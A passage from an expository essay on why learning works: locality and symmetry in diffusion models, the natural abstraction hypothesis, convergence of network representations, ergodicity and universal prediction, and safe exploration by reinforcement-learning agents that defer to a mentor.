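Symmetry doesn't guarantee success either. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that can only obtain approximate averages over the data, which is how gradient descent gets its information. If a yes-or-no function of $n$ bits stays the same whenever the bits rotate around a ring, a learner may need about $2^n/n$ of these averages instead of about $2^n$. For 100 bits that is still around $10^{28}$. The paper proves similar results for some small networks with built-in symmetry. These are worst cases, though, and may seldom occur in nature.

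Batterman and Woodward's own account relies on the statistics of images. They describe a set of photographs of a New Jersey park in which the distribution of contrast keeps the same shape at every scale, as pixels are averaged in ever larger blocks. Correlations between pairs of pixels are enough to judge whether two pixels belong to the same object, but not to identify the object. In images of handwritten digits, counting how often three pixels at fixed distances are all white separates sevens from fours better than counting pairs does. If this is right, a quadratic $H$ can capture the texture of a photograph but not the difference between a cat and a dog.

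They also cite other researchers' experiments, in which networks seem to use the average values of pixels first, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then more complicated correlations. This begins to explain how networks learn to find dogs from pixels. But the case they work through in detail is a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two rectangles of points, so their explanation of how networks find dogs is still mostly a proposal.

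### Locality in image generators

Image generators provide a more direct test of locality, because researchers can see which parts of a picture a network uses. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture appears. Engineers train it by adding noise to real pictures and rewarding the network for restoring the originals. A network that did this task perfectly could only generate copies of its training pictures. Real diffusion models generate new pictures, so they must perform the task imperfectly in some useful way.

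In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute the useful failure to locality and symmetry. They studied convolutional networks, which treat all positions in a picture alike and restore each pixel from a patch around it, and worked out the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. It builds a mosaic in which each patch resembles a patch of some training picture and neighbouring patches fit together. Their formula requires no training, though it takes the patch size at each noise level from the trained network. It predicted the individual pictures that trained networks produced from the same noise, with a median $r^2$ (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets. For networks with *attention*, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly, the figure fell to 0.77. The theory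 also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs, since each patch is restored without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the networks' locality comes mainly from the images they are trained on, rather than from engineers' design choices, as those results suggest. They compare the networks with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only adds up pixels with fixed weights. If two neighbouring pixels have a brightness variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and noise with a variance of 0.5 is added to each, the filter estimates the first pixel's deviation from its average as 0.48 times its own noisy deviation plus 0.31 times its neighbour's. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the weights would be 0.67 and zero. In ordinary photographs,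 nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the filter gives them most of the weight without being designed to.

Trained networks of several designs behaved much like this filter. They used compact patches when trained on varied small photographs, but when trained on centred faces, they also drew on the other eye to restore a pixel in one eye. Lukoianov and colleagues could give a network an arbitrary non-local pattern by imperceptibly changing its training pictures. The filter matched the outputs of trained networks better than earlier formulas had, and putting its patterns into Kamb and Ganguli's theory gave the best match. These results fit an observation in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* that diffusion models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data.

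The program that watched the Game of Life had to assume locality from the start, but a Wiener filter needs only the weaker assumption that pairs of pixels matter, and learns locality from the data. On the ten-by-ten grid, a learner can start with all 5,050 coefficients and discover that most are close to zero. Knowing the correlations in advance still seems to help. *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) reports that building a fixed Wiener filter into an image generator made it easier to train on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

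The faces also show that local physics can produce non-local data. A person's two eyes match because the same genes guided their growth, so neither eye has to influence the other directly.

In *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the distant parts of a picture reveal about a pixel once the ring of pixels around it is known, which is closer to Lin and colleagues' definition of locality. They prove that if this quantity, the *conditional mutual information*, falls exponentially as the ring widens, a network can remove the noise using only small patches. In pictures of handwritten digits, it was small when there was almost no noise, because the ring nearly determines the pixel, and also when there was almost nothing but noise. It was large in between, when noise made up about 30 to 40% of the mixture.

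They then tested this by generating digits. A model that used seven-by-seven patches throughout produced nothing recognisable. When a network that took the whole image as input handled the middle stretch, from 50% noise down to 20%, the digits were as good as an ordinary diffusion model's. When the patch model handled the middle stretch and the whole-image network handled the rest, many digits were unreadable. The middle stretch probably determines which digit appears, and doing so probably requires the whole image. The same limit may explain the miscounted limbs that Kamb and Ganguli describe and Batterman and Woodward's doubts about pairs of pixels. Locality explains much more about how networks learn the texture of images than about how they learn what the images show.

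### Language and other data

Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to have more complicated Hamiltonians than simple physical systems, but to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. They point out that if a random sample of artists is asked to draw a cute kitten, the pictures will have a complicated distribution, even though the instruction is short and the artists' brains store only a modest amount of information about cats.

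Comparing language with random functions is too weak a test, though, because everything that people or machines produce, including encrypted messages, comes from a process with far fewer than $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ parameters. A better question is whether language has something like the sparse structure of the grid. Each word may depend strongly on only a few others, but those are clearly not always adjacent, so language is not local in that sense. In "the keys to the cabinet by the door are missing", the verb is plural because of a noun seven words earlier, and a novel may depend on a detail from its first chapter.

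Sparse structure of that kind would preserve most of the reduction in what has to be learned. If the 180 pairs that matter among the 100 cells were scattered at random instead of being neighbours, the learner would still need only 280 coefficients, plus about 1,100 bits to specify which of the 4,950 possible pairs matter. But it would no longer know in advance which pairs those are. Attention layers suit this situation because they can link any two positions and choose the links according to the content. This makes it plausible that part of the argument applies to language, but nobody has derived a sparse Hamiltonian for text from physics, and grammar does not follow directly from local forces.

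The entries in tables of data, such as medical records or bank accounts, have no natural neighbours. Batterman and Woodward predict that networks should do worse on tables than on images, and cite comparisons from 2022 in which decision-tree methods did better than networks. Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional networks still predicted well on tables, so the disadvantage is only relative.

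## Does locality determine which concepts a learner forms?

Locality can shrink the set of rules a learner must consider, but two learners could still describe the same local world in different terms. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects them mostly to agree. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims: many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world, humans already use most of these abstractions, and they mostly consist of information that matters far from its source. An abstraction here is a short summary, such as the six numbers that give a water bottle's position and orientation without describing its molecules.

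Wentworth cites the way babies learn words as evidence. A learner with no assumptions would need an astronomical number of labelled pictures to learn which ones show an apple, but a baby needs only one or two, so it must already have some idea of which things are likely to have a name. That seems right, but the idea could come from human evolution rather than from anything other minds would share. The argument that other minds would share it depends on what happens to information as it travels.

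### The telephone theorem

Wentworth thinks that information travels through a local world as it does in the children's game of telephone, where each player whispers a message to the next and the last player usually hears nonsense. A hot toaster can affect a distant thermometer only by warming the air around it, which warms the next layer, and so on. Each layer is a Markov blanket, so the thermometer's reading can't contain any information about the toaster that a layer in between has lost.

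Suppose the first player tosses two fair coins and leaves them on a table. The second player lays out a copy on another table, but one time in ten she turns both coins over by mistake. Each later player copies the previous player's table with the same risk of error.

| Copies made | Chance that the left coin shows its original face | Bits left about the faces | Bits left about whether the coins match |
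|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 1 |

The mistake never changes whether the two coins match, so that one bit survives for ever, while the other disappears. The *telephone theorem* generalises this. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the $n$th copy. The mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ can never rise along the chain and can never fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. In that limit, successive messages share a feature,

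$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}),$$

with a probability that approaches 1, and this feature contains everything that $M_n$ still reveals about $M_0$. In the game with the coins, the feature is whether they match.

The feature can be spread over many imperfect copies. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of the new ones, and so on. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Individual strings become unreliable, but the average length in each generation still estimates the original length with an error whose standard deviation is below $\sigma$. This is because the new errors in a large generation nearly cancel.

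*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Lang, Jenner and Chan) gives a formal proof of the theorem. It also distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's claim that a certain kind of redundant information describes those abstractions. The first could be true even if the second is false.

Another critic called the theorem close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that a chain cannot go on losing information for ever. That is a little harsh, but the theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small, which the hypothesis needs. Starlight, for example, keeps its detail across light years of nearly empty space, and a hard drive can preserve billions of bits for years. Wentworth later conceded that he had assumed a small summary from physical intuition, and that this assumption arguably does not hold in general.

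The loss of information requires noise as well as locality. Locality forces the information through every table, and the players' mistakes destroy it on the way. If the players never made mistakes, both bits would reach the end of the line, even though the chain would be just as local. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, help predict the distant future. Which quantities remain useful depends on conservation laws as much as on locality.

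### Natural latents

The telephone theorem describes what information is available at a distance, but not how a learner will represent it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, address part of that gap. A *latent* is a variable that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions:

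- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone.

Two rolls of a die are independent once you know its bias, but you can't determine the bias from one roll. You can estimate it quite accurately from either of two batches of 500 rolls, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the batches. Temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, because you can estimate it from either region and the regions are almost independent once you know it.

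Whether the coins match is also a natural latent between the coins on the first table and those on the table ten copies later. Either table determines it exactly, and once it is known, the tables share only 0.008 bits. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case. If a system's state splits into a part that stays constant and a part that becomes thoroughly mixed, the constant part should be approximately a natural latent between the system's early and late states.

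Their main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose first that Alice's latent is natural. Each observation determines it, so it is information that they share. Bob's latent must contain everything they share because it satisfies mediation, so it determines Alice's. For the other direction, suppose that any latent satisfying mediation determines Alice's. Bob can use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

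The magnetised coins that agree nine times in ten have no exact natural latent, because every combination of faces is possible and so neither coin determines anything about the other. One learner could explain the agreement by treating the right coin as a faulty copy of the left, and another could do the reverse. They would make identical predictions with different concepts, and neither concept would determine the other.

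The theorem tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, one latent determines the other to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most tosses in each batch were heads. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the bias must determine that majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so they recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches instead of treating each roll separately.

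Locality is not an assumption in this mathematics, but it matters because it creates long noisy chains, and the two ends of such a chain tend to have a natural latent. The theorem also doesn't require Bob to store his latent in a convenient form. In the interview, Wentworth accepts that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He expects training and evolution to favour natural abstractions because both favour strategies that keep working when the data change a little. This is a plausible hypothesis about learners, but it is separate from the theorem.

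### Which variables?

*Abstractions are not Natural* objects that abstractions depend on the observer. In the coin game, for example, someone who can see only the left coin on each table would find that nothing survives the journey and have no reason to form the concept of matching. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are.

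One partial reply is that Alice and Bob need to agree only about these two observations and can differ about everything else. Another is that some latents survive many choices of variables. For example, the temperature of a gas is natural over almost any two regions that are large enough and far enough apart. But Wentworth accepts that the information distant regions share can depend on direction. If a house beams a television episode from a directional antenna, the air shares the whole episode inside the beam and none of it elsewhere. He adds that anyone who wants to affect distant things must do so through the information that reaches those things, so agents with different goals would still have a reason to care about the same summaries.

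The assumption of identical predictions causes another problem. A commenter, daniel c, points out that people want to say water is the same concept before and after chemists discover that it is H₂O, although the discovery changes their predictions. He thinks a version of natural latents based on Solomonoff's ideal learner handles this case better, and expects the final theory to need a weaker notion of when two concepts are the same.

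### Renormalisation

Physicists use a method called *renormalisation* to discard short-range detail. Suppose each atom in a long row points up or down, and neighbours agree nine times in ten. A coarse-graining step removes every second atom and works out the rule for those that remain. Atoms two places apart agree 82% of the time, so the thinner row follows a rule of the same form with a weaker link between neighbours. The correlation between neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and each further step squares it again, which leaves 0.03 after four steps. Squaring leaves only correlations of 0 and 1 unchanged, so in this row, as in the game of telephone, information is eventually either lost or perfectly conserved.

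More generally, Alexander, Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Autodidactic Universe*, write a step from fine variables $v$ to coarse variables $h$ as

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h) - H(v)},$$

where $H$ and $H'$ are the old and new Hamiltonians, and $T$ describes how the coarse variables summarise the fine ones, for instance by a majority vote in each block of atoms. In two or three dimensions, repeated steps can take very different materials to the same rule, which explains why some fluids and magnets obey the same laws near their critical points. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the two claims differ. In renormalisation, one method of description finds the same large-scale behaviour in many materials. The hypothesis needs many learners to find the same description of one world, and in renormalisation the physicist chooses $T$.

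*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014) connects the method to restricted Boltzmann machines, which are neural networks with one layer of visible units, one layer of hidden units, and no connections inside a layer. The network assigns an energy $E(v,h)$ to each combination of visible and hidden states. If we choose $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$, the original Hamiltonian cancels, and the formula for coarse-graining becomes the network's formula for the probabilities of its hidden states. *Quantum fields as deep learning* (2017) also obtains the exact match from one particular choice of $T$, with one renormalisation step for each pair of layers.

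The match is exact but not very informative, because we can choose such a $T$ for any restricted Boltzmann machine, including one that summarises its data badly. The two procedures also have different aims, since a physicist adjusts $T$ so that the coarse and fine descriptions have the same thermodynamic free energy, while training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the network's distribution. Coarse-graining reduces the number of variables, but a network's hidden layer is often larger than its input. Renormalisation is only an analogy for today's networks, which are not stacks of Boltzmann machines.

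### Do trained networks converge?

If the hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, and called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation, then each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

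Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pictures, where chance would give about 1%, but it fell to 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 35 to 62% in collections of one million and 15 million. With few pictures to choose from, both kinds of model may put a car next to any other car, but with millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories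 but arrange the details differently. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, but it is roughly what we would expect if only coarse summaries are universal.

Other measures, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of the data at once. CKA gives two representations a similarity score from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that large networks get higher scores by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to search for a match. They corrected for this in 204 pairs of vision and language models by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but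 not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so whether networks also converge on the whole arrangement remains an open question.

Models of matter are a better test of a hypothesis about physics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas as text, and others take the positions of atoms in space. The better the models predicted the energy of materials, the more their representations resembled those of the best model. For small molecules, however, one family of models was accurate but represented the molecules quite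 differently. On structures unlike their training data, nearly all the models performed badly but had very similar representations, because they all missed the same information. Agreement between learners is therefore not enough to show that they have found a real feature of the world.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found something similar in 16 language models that answered 800 reasoning questions. CKA was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's decision and 0.274 in the layers after it. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so architecture alone can produce a high score. Some other measures avoid this problem. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*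 (2026) reports almost no similarity between untrained models on its own measure.

### Shared data and shared tasks

Networks may also have similar representations because they learned from the same web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training pairs of small networks on datasets with a controlled overlap. Networks that shared more examples generally had more similar representations. In another experiment, both networks saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits but could be given different labels, so one might learn to name shapes and the other digits. Similarity rose as the tasks became more alike. The mutual information between overlap and similarity was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 when both varied together. The experiments used different datasets, so these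 figures are only roughly comparable.

The experiment with labels is some evidence against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the representations changed with the task even though the images stayed the same. Wentworth could answer that training a network only to name shapes does little to make it model the rest of its world, whereas general-purpose systems face many tasks at once. Convergence would then depend on the breadth of a learner's tasks as well as on the world.

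Large models may agree partly because their training data overlap, and *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable. It points out that vision and language models agree although they train on different kinds of data. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because people choose which photographs to take and what to write about them, so pictures and text share human interests as well as a physical world. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four language models grouped concepts that often occur together, while only one reliably grouped true synonyms in different wording. This looks more like shared statistics of text than a shared grasp of meaning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the representations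 are converging to.

None of these experiments varied the locality of the world, so even strong convergence would not show that locality caused it. A more direct test would be to train several kinds of learner on noisy automata, some with local rules and some in which distant cells influence each other directly, and see whether the learners agree more in the local worlds.

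## When does ergodicity make learning possible, and what happens when it fails?

Local structure can make a world easier to learn, but a learner still sees only one history of that world and can't rerun it to see others. Ergodicity is the condition under which a single, long enough history reveals the whole process that generated it.

### One long history

Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, define a stationary process as ergodic if every event that is unchanged by a shift in time has probability 0 or 1. For the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, "every toss lands heads" is such an event, and its probability is 1/2, so the process is not ergodic.

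George Birkhoff proved the main theorem in 1931. Let $x$ be a history, $T^k x$ the same history seen from $k$ steps later, and $f$ any quantity with a finite average. If the process is stationary and ergodic, then with probability 1

$$\frac{f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T^2x) + \dots + f(T^{n-1}x)}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; E[f] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}.$$

For example, let $f$ be 1 if the next three days are all rainy and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the frequency of three rainy days in a row so far, and the right side is their probability. The frequency approaches the probability for every finite pattern of weather, and the probabilities of the finite patterns determine the whole process. A learner that could observe the weather indefinitely could therefore work out its probability law from one record.

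Prediction doesn't require ergodicity. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, someone who sees the first toss can predict all the rest. More generally, any stationary process can be treated as an ergodic process picked at random from a set and then observed. A forecaster only has to predict the process that was picked, but can't learn from watching it which others were in the set.

### What a forecaster can achieve

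Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that observed frequencies are eventually right, but a forecaster wants more than that. In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked two questions about forecasting. Morvai (2003), in *Guessing the Output of a Stationary Binary Time Series*, explains them using the example of a forecaster who predicts rain and knows only that the weather is stationary and ergodic.

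Cover asked whether some forecasting method would always converge on the true chance of rain, given the past, in two settings. In the first, the day to be forecast stays fixed, and the forecaster receives records that go further and further back before it. Donald Ornstein found a method that always converges in this setting. In the second, the forecaster starts with an empty record and must estimate the next day's chance of rain every day as the record grows. David Bailey proved that no method always converges in this setting. For any method, there is some stationary ergodic weather for which the estimate is badly wrong infinitely often, roughly because a growing record keeps bringing the forecaster into situations that have never come up before.

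But the bad days can become rare. Bailey also observed that with a method like Ornstein's, the *average* error falls to zero. In *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series*, Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai (1999) use this to prove a result Paul Algoet had found earlier. Let $L^*$ be the error rate of someone who knows the laws of the process and its infinite past. If each day's weather matches the previous day's nine times in ten, and nothing else helps predict it, $L^*$ is 1/10. Algoet showed that no predictor can have a long-run error rate below $L^*$, and that a single *universal* predictor reaches $L^*$ for every stationary ergodic process.

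Györfi and colleagues also built a simpler universal predictor. It consults a panel of experts, where expert $k$ looks up every earlier occasion on which the last $k$ days were the same as now and predicts whatever followed most often. The experts vote, and each one's weight falls exponentially with its mistakes. After $n$ days, the predictor's expected error rate exceeds that of the best expert by at most

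$$2.01\sqrt{\frac{\log_2 n + 1}{n}},$$

which is less than one percentage point after a million days. This bound holds for any sequence at all, like Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction. The proof needs ergodicity only to show that experts with long memories get close to $L^*$.

There is no general bound on how long that takes. Suppose we pick a random string of a million bits and repeat it for ever, starting at a random point. Once the string is fixed, the process is stationary and ergodic, and $L^*$ is zero because anyone who knows the string can predict every bit. But averaged over all possible strings, every predictor gets half of the first million bits wrong, just as in the no-free-lunch theorems. So for any predictor there is a string on which it does no better than a coin toss for a million steps, and the same argument works for strings of any length.

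The known methods can also be very slow in practice. Györfi and colleagues report that earlier estimators of Ornstein's kind need unrealistic amounts of data even for simple processes. Morvai gets around Bailey's result by letting the forecaster abstain on some days, and proves that the estimates converge on the days chosen for forecasts. But the forecaster has to wait until the entire record up to the previous forecast repeats. With a fair coin, if one forecast comes after ten tosses, the next typically comes after about a thousand, and the one after that after roughly $10^{300}$.

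People often apply stationary models to things they know are not stationary, such as the stock market, hoping the models will be good enough. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists...*, asked whether a universal predictor could justify this hope by succeeding on every source that at least one stationary ergodic predictor gets right, including sources that are neither stationary nor ergodic. They proved that no such predictor exists.

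The proof uses a token that moves along an endless board. For any fixed sequence of bits $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the token starts at square 1 and outputs $x_j$ whenever it is on square $j$. From square $j$ it moves to square $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$, and otherwise goes back to square 1. The token keeps returning to the start, so in the long run its output is stationary and ergodic. But the chance that it runs straight through the first $n$ squares is $1/(n+1)^2$, which is large compared with $2^{-n}$. As a predictor of the sequence, the token wastes only about 41 bits on the first million symbols, and the waste per symbol tends to zero.

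So every sequence has a stationary ergodic predictor that predicts it correctly. A universal predictor would have to succeed on every sequence, which is impossible because an adversary can always choose whichever next bit the predictor gave the lower probability. This argument fails for predictors with limited memory, and a universal predictor does exist for all the sources they can handle. The hope about the stock market is reasonable if a short-memory model is good enough, but stationarity and ergodicity alone don't justify it.

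### Is the physical world ergodic?

In *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) points out that physicists assume ergodicity for gases at equilibrium and that the resulting theory works very well, though he argues that economists should not assume it. A gas doesn't have time to visit all its states, so the theory must work for some other reason. A system of 100 parts with two states each has $2^{100}$ states, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If one part flipped every nanosecond and the system never visited the same state twice, it would still need more than $10^{21}$ seconds to visit them all, which is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A gas would need far longer, because even a thimbleful of air has more than $10^{19}$ molecules.

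Coarse quantities settle much faster. If each flip affects a randomly chosen part, we can track the fraction of the 100 parts that are up. Its average over a single microsecond is typically within about two percentage points of the long-run value of 50%. Someone who needs only coarse quantities can therefore treat the system as ergodic, even though nobody could wait long enough to see all its exact states.

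The world as a whole does not seem to be stationary, let alone ergodic. Its thermodynamic entropy is still rising, stars use up their fuel, and extinct species do not return. Ergodicity is at best an approximate property of some parts of the world over limited periods, such as the air in a room over an afternoon.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human beings and their environments are non-ergodic. A learner's error on its training data is a guide to its future error only if the future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say this is never the case in a non-ergodic environment, so even excellent training results don't guarantee good performance later.

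Landgrebe and Smith's premise is plausible, but their argument has several gaps. A change of distribution is a failure of stationarity, not ergodicity. The trick coin is non-ergodic, yet its later tosses have the same distribution as its earlier ones. A learner can also succeed without a guarantee. Bailey's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee even for ergodic processes, and people learn in the same environment that is supposed to make learning impossible for machines. Landgrebe and Smith think that brains do something nobody can model mathematically, which may or may not be true but doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, but a human life is also only one trajectory. And they accept that language models are already very effective at software engineering if people review the output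 carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing learned in training applies to new cases.

### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

The failure of ergodicity is more serious for agents than for weather forecasters, because an agent's mistakes can take away its options, while a wrong forecast doesn't affect the weather.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain that much of the field assumes an ergodic environment, meaning one where the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, connect a stricter textbook definition to Birkhoff's sense of the word. This definition requires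 that, for each fixed policy, there is only one set of states in which the agent can end up circulating. In the long run, and leaving aside strict cycles, the average reward along one history then equals the average over many histories.

Ergodicity is a convenient assumption because it lets an agent try every action in every state as often as it likes, and the reward lost by exploring becomes negligible over a long enough life. Researchers have long known that agents designed to explore this way fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that the problem persists under a much weaker requirement.

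An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could get from the agent's current position. This standard is undemanding. Even an agent in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent to meet the standard with probability 1 in every environment that a program can simulate. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it measures learning as the KL divergence between its beliefs after exploring and its beliefs before.

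The 2020 theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen to an asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing a great many others.

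The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button five times and will never press it again, although it keeps walking past it for ever. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that a sixth press brings maximal reward for the rest of time. Because the agent never makes that press, it can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both and never gets the reward in the second. But a program could simulate the second world, so by assumption the agent must become optimal there, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often, and the same argument applies to any longer sequence of actions. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

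One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He could not have become asymptotically optimal, because he never tried it.

The theorem does not specify how long destruction takes. An agent could also count as "incapacitated" without having lost anything it cared about, if it made itself safer every year so that its risk of destruction fell towards zero. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction might become inaccessible for such unusual reasons. The proof also assumes that the agent rules out no computable world, however contrived, so an agent that assumes something about its world can avoid the conclusion, much as with the no-free-lunch theorems.

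A Bayesian agent does this by treating some worlds as improbable. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. At first, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops exploring for good. This is sensible, but if the date is step 101, the agent will never get the higher reward.

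### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it currently believes is best or defers to the mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor is, but its own choices are not guaranteed to be, because it might generalise badly and enter a trap that it believes is harmless.

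They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since only Mentee had access to the mentor, but it shows why a mentor is useful, because a learner can't safely find out about traps by itself.

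Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, obtained a stronger guarantee for a simpler environment. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the environment has finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there, so it never risks a trap if the mentor never does. If the mentor also always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent eventually sees what it needs to, and its *regret*, the total reward it loses over its lifetime compared with the best policy, is finite. Mentee's guarantee is weaker because it compares Mentee only with the mentor, and only from whatever situation Mentee has reached.

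Kosoy's method depends on the agent returning to the same states. A chatbot never returns to the same state, because the person it is talking to remembers the conversation so far. The rule "only do what the mentor did here" would therefore leave the chatbot with no permitted actions. Mentee has to generalise from the mentor's behaviour instead, which lets it cope with a larger class of worlds but also makes it less safe.

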